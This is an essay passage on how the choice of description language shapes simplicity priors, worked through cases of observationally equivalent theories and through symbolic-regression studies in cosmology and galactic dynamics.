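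In *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs found signs that binding a variable, which lets a rule refer to the same thing more than once, adds no complexity to the rules people consider. If reusing parts of a rule generally adds little complexity, human languages of thought may be closer to the self-extending kind than a list of connectives suggests.

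### Does one language fit all of human learning?

*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that the length of a formal description is generally unrelated to how easy people find it, and that ease depends on which operations the mind happens to have. For example, people notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than they notice that it contains two copies of a shape, although symmetry requires reflecting the shape as well as copying it.

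His best evidence comes from patterns that are easy to learn in one setting and hard in another. Adults can learn a repetition pattern in a word's vowels but not in its consonants, while rats do equally well with both. Adults can also learn repetition patterns over categories such as animals and clothes, but not over nouns and verbs. The formal rule is the same in each case, so its length when written with "and", "or" and "not" can't explain the difference.

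This is a serious problem for treating any one measure of length as universal. It is less of a problem for inferring the primitives from behavior. Endress accepts that this is possible and recommends that measures of complexity use the primitives learners actually have. But his examples suggest that a language fitted to colored shapes may not predict how people learn words or sounds. A modeler could choose different primitives for each domain and set how much each one adds to a description's length. With enough freedom in these choices, however, the model could fit almost any pattern of difficulty, because any prior corresponds to some description language.

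## Theories that fit all possible observations equally well

In the parity example, a learner runs out of evidence after seeing all 256 objects, but some pairs of theories can't be distinguished by any evidence. Two theories are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probability to every possible observation. The likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so observations never change their odds. If a change of language shifts their prior odds by 20 bits, people who use the two languages will disagree about the odds by a factor of about a million, however much they observe.

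Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even if the sample grows without limit. Observational equivalence is the extreme case of an identification problem, because no possible observation can distinguish the theories. The "green" and "grue" hypotheses fit the data so far equally well, but they are not observationally equivalent because they predict different future observations.

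### Flat space or curved space

Henri Poincaré imagined a world inside a large sphere of radius R. The temperature at distance r from the center is proportional to R² − r², so it falls to absolute zero at the surface. The size of every body is proportional to its temperature, so bodies shrink as they move outward, and light bends to match. The inhabitants never notice the shrinking, because their rulers shrink too. They also never reach the surface, because their steps get shorter as they approach it.

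Suppose they draw a circle around the center whose radius measures R by their rulers. Euclidean geometry predicts a circumference of 6.3R, but they measure 11.4R, because the rulers they lay around the circle have shrunk to 42 percent of their length at the center. This result fits a theory in which space is flat and bodies shrink, but it also fits one in which bodies keep their length and space has constant negative curvature. The two theories agree on every measurement. Hans Reichenbach later used the term "universal force" for an influence like the one that shrinks the rulers, which affects all materials alike and cannot be blocked.

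We can compare the theories' lengths using the 5-bit-per-symbol code we used for the parity rule. In the curved theory, the curvature is −4/R² and bodies keep their length. In the flat theory, the curvature is zero and bodies shrink by a factor of 1 − r²/R². If the language has no symbol for curvature, each theory instead needs a formula for distance in terms of coordinates, and the curved theory's formula contains the same factor.

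| Language | Curved space | Flat space with a universal force | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a symbol for curvature | 11 symbols | 15 symbols | A million to 1 for curved |
| Has formulas for distance instead | 15 symbols | 15 symbols | Even |
| The same, but distances are Euclidean unless a theory states otherwise | 15 symbols | 11 symbols | A million to 1 for flat |

None of the three languages is strange, yet switching from the first to the third makes a difference of 40 bits that no measurement will reduce. Poincaré expected physicists always to keep Euclidean geometry because it is the simplest, but general relativity uses curved spacetime. He was judging the simplicity of the geometry alone, while a description of the whole theory also includes the forces.

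Reichenbach proposed to settle such cases by setting universal forces to zero. He considered this a convention because he thought no facts depended on the choice. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, lists him among the philosophers who held that theories with the same predictions are the same theory. On that view, the odds in the table compare two wordings of the same theory, so it makes no sense to ask which one is true.

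### Kilograms and pounds

A structural causal model gives each variable an equation that determines it from its causes and random noise. Bengio and colleagues mention two such models that nothing can distinguish. In one, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in the other, the reverse is true. Their framework does not allow a cause to come later than its effect, but that rule excludes neither model because an object has both masses at once.

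A pound is exactly 0.45359237 kilograms. In a language with both multiplication and division, the two conversion equations are equally long, because one multiplies by this number and the other divides by it. In a language with only multiplication, the model that computes pounds from kilograms must multiply by 2.2046226…, whose digits never end. At four bits per digit, each further digit makes that model 16 times less probable. Leaving out division therefore favors the model that treats pounds as the cause, and no weighing could correct this.

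The preference is absurd, because nobody can change an object's mass in pounds without changing its mass in kilograms. It arises because the models treat two names for one quantity as separate variables. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to their formalism, which does not yet handle logical constraints directly.

### Two versions of quantum mechanics

In the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, developed by John von Neumann and Paul Dirac, particles have no definite positions. A wave function describes their state and changes smoothly until a measurement, when it jumps to a state that matches the result. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions. The wave function never jumps, and an additional equation determines how it guides the particles.

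Physicists generally regard the two theories as observationally equivalent. Weatherall explains that establishing this requires showing that every measurement can count as a measurement of position, and the existing arguments rely on assumptions about which instruments are possible in principle.

Supporters of the standard formulation can object that Bohmian mechanics adds positions and a guiding equation without improving any prediction. For one particle, that equation takes about 12 symbols, or 60 bits in the 5-bit code. Supporters of Bohmian mechanics can answer that the standard formulation adds a rule for the jumps, which takes about 10 symbols if "measurement" is a primitive. The two theories are then almost equally long. But if the primitives must be physical terms, the standard formulation must also define which physical processes are measurements. Physicists have no agreed definition,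 and even a 20-symbol definition would shift the odds by 100 bits toward Bohmian mechanics. A precise definition might also make the two theories' predictions differ, because a wave function that jumps at a definite point can behave slightly differently from one that never jumps.

The two sides can also disagree about whether the positions add complexity. Bohmian mechanics specifies only a probability distribution for the starting positions, so a simplicity prior treats them as outcomes of chance and adds no complexity for them, even though writing out every particle's exact position would take an unlimited number of bits. Someone who measures simplicity by how much exists according to a theory will count the positions as added complexity.

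The philosopher John Norton doubts that cases like these are a real problem for science. According to Weatherall, Norton argues that two theories that agree on all observations must be so closely related that either they are the same theory or one is clearly worse, for example because it contains unnecessary structure. In the quantum dispute, however, each side thinks the other's theory contains the unnecessary structure.

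### A predicate that makes any theory short

These examples use languages that somebody might seriously adopt, but *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) shows what happens when any primitive is allowed. Lewis held that the laws of nature are the regularities in the system of truths that best combines simplicity with information. Because simplicity depends on vocabulary, he considered a perverse vocabulary.

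For any theory S, however complicated, let F be a predicate that applies to everything in worlds where S holds and to nothing in other worlds. If F is a primitive, "everything is F" states S in 4 symbols, or 20 bits. This sentence implies everything that S implies, because F things exist only in worlds where S holds. Simplicity then doesn't limit the best system, which can include every truth about the world in one short axiom, so every regularity would be a law, even an accidental one.

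This is the same trick as reserving the codeword 0 for a favorite hypothesis, but it uses a predicate. Anyone can use it to favor either of two observationally equivalent theories, and no data will then count against the result.

Lewis answered that the primitives in the axioms may refer only to perfectly natural properties, those that mark the most basic real similarities between things, and F is not one of them. We don't need to know the natural properties in advance, because physicists discover them together with the laws. They posited the "colors" of quarks, for example, because they could not find a satisfactory system of laws without them.

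Under Lewis's rule, the two causal models would become one, because "mass in kilograms" and "mass in pounds" name the same property and a language of natural properties would need only one word for it. The rule also counts against the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, because "measurement" is very unlikely to be a perfectly natural property. It does not settle the geometry case, because one theory posits a universal force and the other does not.

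Even a complete list of natural properties would not determine a prior, because we would still have to choose the length of each symbol's codeword and the connectives, which mattered so much for the parity rule. Lewis called defining simplicity "an unsolved and difficult problem", though one that his restriction made less hopeless.

### How could anyone know which properties are natural?

Callender and Cohen (2010) object in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood* that Lewis's rule makes the laws unknowable. They imagine two worlds in which "all Fs are Gs" belongs to the simplest and strongest system, where F is an ordinary predicate rather than Lewis's perverse one. F and G are perfectly natural in the first world but not in the second. Someone who had seen all of history and had unlimited computing power still could not tell which world they were in.

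A defender of Lewis can accept this, since there may be facts that nobody can discover. But that does not help someone who has to write down a prior. Competing claims about which properties are natural fit all possible observations equally well, so choosing between them requires a prior, and a simplicity prior depends on the choice of language.

Shamik Dasgupta has raised a further difficulty. Besides the natural properties there are "shmatural" ones, related to them as "grue" is to "green". If theories in terms of natural properties have a special value, theories in terms of shmatural properties have a corresponding "shmvalue", and Dasgupta asks what makes the first better. In *Dasgupta's Detonation*, Sider (2022) replies that the challenge is really about objectivity, and that a proper account of it can meet the challenge.

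Callender and Cohen's proposal does not use natural properties. They accept that one cannot compare the simplicity of systems with different basic kinds. Instead, one chooses a set of kinds, finds the best system in those terms, and calls its regularities laws relative to that choice. Physicists who care about mass, charge and spin might get Schrödinger's equation, and ecologists might get a law of population growth. "Everything is F" is a law relative to F, but nobody is interested in F. Demarest and Wilhelm (2026), in *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System*, report that philosophers still use both approaches.

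The proposal to judge simplicity relative to a vocabulary works better for laws than for priors. A physicist's law and an ecologist's law can both be laws, each relative to its own vocabulary. But if a prior based on one vocabulary favors curved space over flat space by a million to one, and a prior based on another favors flat space by the same odds, a person who has to bet cannot adopt both.

### Two theories or one theory in two wordings

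In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The new version contradicts the old one, but most people would say that only the words have changed. Quine proposed that two formulations express the same theory if replacing the predicates of one with formulas in the other's vocabulary makes it logically equivalent to the other.

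*Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) gives a simple case in which reinterpreting predicates can turn one theory into another, but not the reverse. The first theory has the single axiom "everything is P". The second has no predicates and no axioms. If we read "x is P" as "x is identical to x", the first theory's axiom becomes a logical truth, which makes the theory equivalent to the second. But the second theory has no predicates to reinterpret, so it cannot become the first.

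Clark Glymour's criterion, definitional equivalence, avoids this problem. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if we can add to each one definitions of all the terms that only the other uses, so that the enlarged theories prove exactly the same sentences. A theory of "older than" and a theory of "younger than" are equivalent in this sense, since "A is older than B" can be defined as "B is younger than A", and vice versa. Johannesson's two theories are also equivalent, because defining "P" as "identical to itself" makes the second theory prove that everything is P.

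The kilogram and pound models also seem to pass, apart from the direction of the causal arrow, since each unit can be defined from the other. The geometrical theories fail because the flat theory has a special point, the center, where bodies are largest. All points in the curved theory are alike, so no definition in its vocabulary can pick out the center. Bohmian mechanics likewise has particle positions that cannot be defined from the wave function alone. By Glymour's standard, the theories in each of these two pairs are real rivals, and one theory in each pair posits something that no observation could locate or confirm.

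Philosophers disagree about how strict the criterion for counting two theories as equivalent should be. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) considers a modern case similar to the geometry example, in which gravity is due to curvature in one theory and to a twisting of flat spacetime in the other. It ranks logical equivalence as the strictest standard, followed by definitional equivalence, Morita equivalence (which also allows definitions of new sorts of object) and categorical equivalence. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, argue that definitional equivalence is too strict and categorical equivalence too liberal. A more liberal standard leaves fewer pairs of rivals, so one objection to Quine's standard, according to *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021), is that it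 is too liberal.

Matching form is also not enough to make two theories equivalent. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) points out that Glymour considered his criterion necessary but not sufficient. For example, the same equation describes a weight on a spring and a current in a simple circuit, but the two theories are about different physical systems.

Johannesson proves that if a consistent theory posits infinitely many unobservable entities and a program can list its axioms, then it has an observationally equivalent rival that contradicts it and is not a rewording of it. The proof holds under several definitions of observational equivalence and of rewording, including a liberal standard for what counts as a rewording. It doesn't show that the rivals are scientifically interesting, but a prior over all describable theories has to give them some weight.

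### Adding up the wordings

A prior has to divide probability between rival theories, because at most one of them is true, but not between two wordings of the same theory, which are true or false together. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow several causal models to be true at once if they are the same model written differently.

The weight of a theory should therefore be the sum of the weights of its wordings. If a theory has wordings of 10, 11 and 12 bits, and a rival has a single wording of 10 bits, the odds are 1.75 to 1 in favor of the first theory. It would be a mistake to ask which of its three wordings is correct. The number of wordings can matter more than in this example. Having a million equally short wordings instead of one would raise a theory's weight as much as shortening its only wording by about 20 bits.

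If Reichenbach was right that the two geometrical theories are the same theory, their combined weight is about 2^−55 in the first and third languages in the table, and 2^−74 in the second. If a theory that makes different predictions has the same length in all three languages, the choice of language still shifts the odds between it and the combined theory by 19 bits. Measurements can outweigh that shift, though they could never affect the odds between the two geometries.

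### Does the winner survive translation?

Nomura (2026), in *Creative Integration*, suggests that the choice of language may change how much shorter one description is than another, but usually doesn't change which one is shorter. This proposal is part of a test for whether a new idea really unifies two conflicting accounts. An idea passes only if the unified description is shorter than the old one. One example is Maxwell's theory, which replaced about six separate laws of electricity and magnetism, and many special cases, with four equations.

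Nomura measures a theory by its smallest number of independent "generators", roughly its basic principles and separate stipulations. A translation is admissible if it preserves what one can derive, in both directions. If such a translation changes any count by at most d, it changes the difference between two counts by at most 2d. Suppose the old account has 30 generators and the new one has 20. If d is 4, the difference of 10 stays between 2 and 18, so the new account still has fewer generators. If d is 6, the difference can fall to −2, which would reverse the ranking.

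This is again the two-constant bound on the language shift, with both constants equal to d. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound guarantees a ranking only when d is small. Nomura argues that admissibility also defeats languages that build the new idea into a primitive, because the same translation makes the old account more complex. That does not follow for lengths in bits, since Müller's universal machine U_bad favors one string enormously while making every other program only one bit longer. Lewis's F shows the same problem. A translation has to include the definition of F, which is as long as the theory itself, so d is too large for the bound to guarantee a ranking.

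Counting generators requires a rule for what counts as a single generator. Without such a rule, every finitely stated theory would have a count of 1, because in ordinary logic "and" can join any finite list of axioms into one axiom. Choosing the rule is itself a choice of description language.

The assumptions also exclude theories that need infinitely many axioms and languages that cannot express one of the theories. If the theories' lengths differ by 2d or less, their ranking is not guaranteed to stay the same after translation. In the geometry example, the lengths differ by 4 symbols, so the ranking would be guaranteed only if translation added fewer than 2 symbols. Defining curvature in terms of distance takes far more than that, and the table shows that the ranking reverses.

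Nomura also tested the claim. A different agent restated each of 50 cases, for instance in another natural language or at another level of detail, and the count was repeated to see whether the sign had changed. The sign stayed the same in 85 percent of cases, below the 90 percent passing mark Nomura had set in advance. It stayed the same in 92 percent of the cases of real unification and 78 percent of the cases near the boundary. The figure for cases near the boundary had been 57 percent before the definitions were made clearer. This is fair evidence that ordinary restatement rarely reverses a large difference, but the test did not include languages built to favor one side.

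A prior also depends on how much shorter one theory's description is than its rival's, not only on which is shorter. A theory that is shorter by 3 bits in one language and 300 bits in another passes Nomura's test, but the prior favors it by 8 to 1 in the first language and makes it nearly certain in the second.

### When the ranking matters

As with Solomonoff prediction, the relative weight of theories that make the same predictions never affects a forecast, so someone who only wants forecasts can ignore the dispute over whether space is flat or curved.

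The ranking can affect decisions. Suppose people who sleep badly are more often anxious. In one causal model poor sleep causes anxiety, and in another anxiety causes poor sleep. With suitable numbers, both models give every combination of sleep and anxiety the same probability, so no survey can distinguish them. But only in the first model would a pill that improves sleep reduce anxiety. If the first model has odds of 8 to 1 in one language and 1 to 8 in another, the probability that the pill reduces anxiety is 89 percent in the first language and 11 percent in the second.

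The models predict different results for a trial of the pill, so they are equivalent only as long as nobody intervenes. Data from a trial could soon outweigh a shift of 6 bits. The odds set by the language remain when an experiment is impossible, unethical or too dangerous.

Manski would not use simplicity to choose a model in such a case. He knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he doubts that choosing the simplest one leads to better decisions. He recommends working out the range of outcomes that the data and credible assumptions allow, then choosing a policy without accepting any one theory. For the pill, the range runs from no benefit to the full benefit, and a doctor might still prescribe it if it is cheap and safe. This approach avoids extreme odds that come only from notation. But somebody has to decide which assumptions are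 credible, because if every describable theory counted, including grue-like ones, the range would exclude almost nothing.

The same problem arises with questions about things nobody can observe, which an experiment may not settle. Bohmian mechanics implies that an electron passed through one particular slit in a screen, while standard quantum mechanics does not. Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so we can generally only infer their probability. Behavior usually provides some evidence. For example, a colleague who praises a plan because she believes in it will probably act differently in private from one who only wants a promotion. But if two hypotheses about her motives predict exactly the same behavior in every situation, only the prior can favor one.

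Bengio and colleagues point out that once the data are fixed, a statement such as "the posterior probability that she believes it is below 10 percent" is a definite mathematical claim, so a predictor can get it right even though the belief itself is hidden. But the posterior also depends on the prior. Two predictors could each report their own posterior correctly and still give opposite answers about what she believes, because their priors use different languages.

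## Laws found by symbolic regression: operator sets and complexity weights

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary regression adjusts only the constants in a fixed form, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also tries different forms. Unlike observationally equivalent theories, rival formulas usually make different predictions somewhere, so enough data could distinguish them. But scientists often have to choose a formula with the data they have, and they must specify a description language before the software can run. For real scientific questions, we can therefore calculate, in bits, how much the choice of language affects the comparison between formulas.

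A formula with enough terms can fit any data, including the noise, so the search has to trade error against complexity. Most programs measure complexity by treating a formula as a tree and counting its nodes. The straight line θ₀ + θ₁x has five nodes: the plus and multiplication signs, the variable x, and the constants θ₀ and θ₁, whose values the program fits to the data. Many programs keep only the formulas that are more accurate than every simpler one, called the Pareto front, and then select one of them.

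The description language affects the result through the list of allowed operators, the complexity of each symbol, and the charge for numerical constants.

### Adjustable weights in PySR

The *API Reference* for PySR, a popular free program for symbolic regression, documents the operator set and complexity weights as settings that users can change. By default, PySR allows only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and every operator, variable and constant has a complexity of 1. A user can add sine with a complexity of 2, give constants a higher complexity, or supply a function that calculates complexity differently. Users can also define their own operators, which *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) describes as one of the program's most powerful features.

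Scientists often choose operators that will give a readable formula. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a study of colliding atomic nuclei, allowed only the four arithmetic operations and the second, third and fourth powers. That search could not have returned an exponential law, even if one fit the data well.

PySR selects a formula from the Pareto front by calculating how much the logarithm of the error falls for each added unit of complexity. It picks the formula with the largest fall, ignoring any whose error is more than 1.5 times the smallest. Suppose the formula x has an error of 8, sin(x) an error of 2, and x − x·x·x an error of 1.5. If sine has complexity 1, these formulas have complexities of 1, 2 and 7, and PySR picks sin(x). If sine has complexity 7, sin(x) has complexity 8. It is now more complex and less accurate than the cubic,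 so it is no longer on the front, and PySR picks the cubic.

More data may not reverse this choice. In a Bayesian comparison, the evidence grows with the number of measurements while the prior stays fixed. PySR's score uses the average error, which stabilizes as measurements accumulate, so the ranking may never change. In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) warn that the score might not favor the true formula even with unlimited data.

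The score can also fail for reasons unrelated to the weights. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) generated data by adding random noise to a constant, 31, using three sample sizes and four noise levels. PySR's default settings returned an overcomplicated formula in every case. The score measures improvement over a simpler formula, and no formula is simpler than a constant, so the score can never select a constant.

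### Measuring error and complexity in the same unit

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, avoid a separate selection rule by converting everything into description length. Their method generates every formula up to a certain number of nodes and ranks them by

total length = −log(likelihood) + k log n + length of the constants

A formula with k nodes and n distinct symbols takes k log₂ n bits to encode its structure. The formula square(x) has two nodes and two distinct symbols, so it takes 2 log₂ 2 = 2 bits. The formula x × x has three nodes and two distinct symbols, so it takes 3 bits. Both compute the same function, but including "square" as a primitive shortens the description by one bit, which doubles the function's prior weight.

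The k log n term does not fully encode a formula, because the reader must already know which n symbols the formula uses. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. The formula "x", for example, has one node and one symbol, so it takes 0 bits and has a weight of 1. The Kraft inequality limits the total weight of all formulas to 1, so no other formula could have any weight. One could complete the code by choosing each node from the full list of allowed symbols, which would take 3 bits per node with eight symbols.

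The method chooses how precisely to state each constant. A coarser value takes fewer bits but fits the data less well, and the best step size is √(12/I), where I measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the constant moves away from its best value. The number of bits also depends on how one writes the formula. Suppose the best-fitting multiplier is 3,900, stated in steps of 1 percent of its value. It is 100 steps from zero, which takes 6.6 bits. If the formula contains e^θ instead, θ is 8.27 and needs steps of 0.01 for the same precision, so it is 827 steps from zero, which takes 9.7 bits. Both versions make the same predictions, but the second is 3 bits longer, not counting the extra node for the exponential.

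### When the law needs an operator that is missing

Leaving out an operator can be harmless. Bartlett and colleagues ran a standard test whose target was the bell curve, usually written with an exponential. Their language had only x, constants, reciprocals, the four arithmetic operations and powers. The search still found θ₁·θ₀^(x²), with θ₀ = 0.60653063 and θ₁ = 0.39894231. These are 1/√e and 1/√(2π), the constants of the bell curve. A fitted constant raised to a power can replace an exponential, and here it uses one fewer node.

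Nothing in PySR's default language can replace sine in this way. A sine wave crosses zero infinitely many times, but a formula built from the four arithmetic operations crosses it only finitely many times, unless the formula is zero everywhere. The sine law therefore has no description in that language, so its prior probability is zero and no data can raise it.

If the operator set lacks sine, the search will return an approximation. Between −1 and 1, the formula x − x³/6 is within 0.01 of sin(x), but at x = 6 it gives −30, while the sine is about −0.3. With sine as a primitive, sin(x) takes 2 bits. The cubic, written as x − θ·x·x·x, takes 18 bits plus the length of its constant. If every measurement is taken at x between −1 and 1 and has an error well above 0.01, both formulas fit about equally well. A scientist whose program has sine will then choose the sine wave, one whose program lacks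 it will choose the cubic, and their predictions will differ outside that range.

### The expansion of the universe

Bartlett and colleagues applied their method to the expansion rate of the universe. In the standard cosmological model, the square of that rate is θ₀ + θ₁x³, where x is 1 plus the redshift, so a larger x means an earlier time. The constant term represents dark energy and the cubic term represents matter. The search covered 5.2 million formulas of up to ten nodes. It used two data sets, one with 32 measurements that treat aging galaxies as clocks and one with 1,590 supernovae.

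The standard formula ranked 39th on the galaxy data, where θ₀x² came first, and 37th on the supernova data, where θ₀xˣ came first. The table breaks down the supernova results in bits relative to θ₀xˣ. A negative number means that the formula does better than θ₀xˣ on that component.

| Formula | Rank | Misfit | Structure | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀xˣ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ₀θ₁⁻ˣ | 3 | −6.3 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
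| θ₀ multiplied by x to the power x^θ₁ | 4 | −5.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x³ (standard model) | 37 | −6.2 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

The standard formula fits the supernovae 6.2 bits better than the winning formula, but it ranks below it because its structure takes 8 more bits and its constants take 5.3 more. The winning formula contains xˣ, which physicists don't expect in a law of nature. It fits because matter makes up roughly a third of the universe's present energy, and with that value the two formulas nearly agree at low redshift, where most of the data are.

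The 8-bit difference in structure depends on details of the language that nobody chose with cosmology in mind. The language has no symbol for cubing, so the standard formula contains x·x·x and has nine nodes. Adding a "cube" operator would shorten the formula by 4 bits and move it to just behind the one now in fifth place, if no other formula got shorter. Completing the code by drawing each node from all eight symbols would make the standard formula's structure 12 bits longer than the winner's instead of 8. The odds against the standard formula would be about 8 to 1 with the cube operator, 135 to 1 with the published code and 2,200 to 1 with the completed one.

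Better data could outweigh any of these. Bartlett and colleagues simulated galaxy measurements from the standard model and found that the standard formula would rank first with about 1,000 measurements at today's typical error of 20 percent, or with ten measurements at 5 percent error.

### The acceleration of stars and gas in galaxies

The same group studied a question where the choice of formula matters more to theory. Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter, but a rival theory called MOND changes the law of motion instead. MOND predicts that the observed acceleration equals the acceleration g due to visible matter when g is large, and is proportional to √g when g is small. The theory does not determine the relation between these extremes, so its supporters have proposed several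 formulas for it.

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, fitted 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. They included exponentials, squares and square roots among the operators because earlier formulas had used them, and searched 22.4 million formulas of up to nine nodes. The best formulas were usually proportional to g at high accelerations, as MOND predicts, but showed little sign of the √g behavior it predicts at low ones. This is only weak evidence against MOND, because they found that the search would not be expected to recover a MOND formula even from artificial data generated with it. They attribute this to the limited range and large errors of the measurements.

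Desmond and colleagues call the search "nearly prior-free", but k log n gives very different weights to MOND's formulas. The next table shows the length of each formula's structure, excluding the fitted constant θ. The last column shows the length after adding two ordinary operators, the average of two numbers and their geometric mean (the square root of their product).

| MOND formula | Structure with the study's operators | Structure with two kinds of mean added |
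|---|---|---|
| Exponential: g / (1 − θ^√g) | 20.7 bits | 20.7 bits |
| "Simple": (g + √(g(g + θ))) / 2 | 26.8 bits | 16.3 bits |
| "Standard": √(g(g + √(g² + θ)) / 2) | 34.7 bits | 25.3 bits |

With the study's operators, the exponential formula is about 6 bits shorter than the simple one, which gives it prior odds of 72 to 1. But the simple formula is the arithmetic mean of g and the geometric mean of g and g + θ. In a language that has both means as operators, the simple formula is 4.4 bits shorter than the exponential one, so changing the language shifts the comparison by 10.6 bits. Current data can do little to distinguish the two formulas. *Cusps, cores, and one acceleration* (2026) reports that the two differ by at most a few percent in the region between the two limits, and gets indistinguishable results from them.

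### Learning the prior from existing equations

After the result with xˣ, the group looked for a prior that would favor formulas resembling known physics. Counting nodes cannot do this. For example, sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) and sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) have the same nodes in a different arrangement, but a physicist would expect the second far more often.

In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett and colleagues replaced k log n with an n-gram model, a simple language model in which each operator's probability depends here on the operator directly above it in the tree. They trained it on 161 equations, 120 from physics textbooks, mainly Feynman's lectures, and 41 from Wikipedia pages on equations named after people. If a combination never occurs in these equations, the model uses the frequencies of the individual operators instead, so unfamiliar formulas keep some probability.

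They then ranked the supernova formulas again.

| Prior on structure | Treatment of constants | Winner | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| k log n | Description length | θ₀xˣ | 37th, 7.1 bits behind |
| n-gram model | Description length | (2x² + 1)/θ₀ | 4th, 2.5 bits behind |
| n-gram model | Bayesian average, with a prior set by a small share of the data | θ₀ to the power 1/(θ₁ + 2x) | 4th, 2.8 bits behind |

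The n-gram model partly improved the ranking. It removed xˣ from the top four and moved the standard formula up to fourth, although that formula was not in the training collection. Changing only the treatment of constants put a different formula first, which Bartlett and colleagues themselves find unappealing.

They also tested both priors on five artificial problems with known answers. Node counting did better on most of them, including √x, where the n-gram model tended to prefer x raised to a fitted power. They attribute this to general powers being more common than square roots in the 161 equations. The n-gram model did better on 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), a curve with many scientific uses. These results are consistent with a learned prior helping when the answer resembles its training collection and hurting otherwise.

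### The Bayesian machine scientist

Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues had already taken a prior from published formulas in 2020, for a program they called the Bayesian machine scientist. According to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), their collection had 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia. The program's prior matches the average number of times each operator appears in a formula, and the average of the square of that number, but is otherwise as spread out as possible. These conditions lead to

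prior probability ∝ exp(−Σ(αn + βn²))

where n is the number of times the formula uses an operator, and the sum runs over all operators. Each operator has its own α and β, fitted to the collection. The first use of an operator costs α + β, the second α + 3β and the third α + 5β, so repetition becomes steadily more expensive. The arrangement of the operators makes no difference, which is the limitation that the n-gram model addresses.

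Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue in their review that the choice of prior does not matter in the long run, because the true formula eventually becomes the most probable one as long as its prior probability is above zero. This is correct, but a missing operator can make that probability zero. They also say that any other way of choosing a formula gives results that are "objectively less parsimonious". That is true only if one measures parsimony with their prior. Someone whose prior came from a different collection of formulas would have a different shortest description, and could make the same claim for it.

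*Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022) shows that, with a fixed number of measurements, there is a noise level above which no method can identify the true formula. Roughly, this happens when the true formula's total description becomes longer than that of the formula with the highest prior, which is a constant under the paper's prior. A language that lengthens the true formula lowers this noise level. Near that level, many quite different formulas have almost the same total length, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say this seems to be normal with real data.

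### Choosing the collection

Researchers who derive operator weights from a collection of formulas must choose which formulas to collect, and their choices differ widely. *Parsing the Language of Expression* (2025) builds a separate prior for each scientific field from 10,000 papers. *Distilling Wikipedia mathematical knowledge into neural network models* (2021) lets users select formulas by Wikipedia category. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its operator frequencies from a catalog of theories about the first moments of the universe, then uses them on test problems that include Feynman's equations. Multiplication makes up 17.7 percent of the symbols in that prior, addition 4.5 percent and the exponential 2.1 percent. The ideal codewords for these frequencies are 2.5, 4.5 and 5.6 bits long, so each exponential adds about 3 bits more to a formula's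 length than a multiplication does.

Some of the resulting preferences are accidents of notation. The n-gram model of Bartlett and colleagues gives dividing by a fitted constant a 0.6-bit advantage over multiplying by a fitted constant, although both describe the same curves. They note that training on a different collection of equations could reverse this. Someone also has to decide which operators to count, since x² can be a square, a power or a product.

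Constantin, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical patterns in the equations of physics*, found that an operator's frequency falls exponentially with its rank in four collections of physics formulas, so each step down the ranking adds the same number of bits to the ideal codeword. An operator's codeword length still depends on the collection, because two collections could both follow this pattern while ranking sine and the square root in opposite orders.

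Another approach is to learn the weights during the search. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) treats the operator probabilities as unknown and gives them a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Averaging over this prior gives the same rule as Carnap's λ-continuum, so each time a formula uses an operator, that operator becomes more probable. As in Carnap's system, someone still has to choose the operators and the strength of the initial weights.

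A corpus prior is a numerical version of Goodman's entrenchment, and it depends on people's past habits in the same way. Its advantage over k log n is that people can test the arbitrary part, which is the choice of corpus. They can remove some known laws, train the prior on the rest, and measure how many bits it assigns to the laws left out. If it assigns them few bits, there is some reason to trust that corpus for similar problems. Until people have run this test for the problem at hand, it seems wise to report results under more than one prior, as *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) does by ranking its formulas both with and without the n-gram model.

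### A prior based on the rules of physics

Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, propose a prior that penalizes a new model for breaking well-tested structural rules, such as the conservation of energy, instead of counting its symbols. They call these rules the grammar of a theory. Each rule that the model breaks without independent motivation adds to a total C, and the prior is proportional to e^(−αC). They set α to 1 and usually count each broken rule as 1, so each one multiplies the prior by 0.37, a penalty of 1.4 bits. They support this value of α with estimates that rule-breaking proposals have won between 20 and 40 percent of past disputes, which would put α between 0.4 and 1.4.

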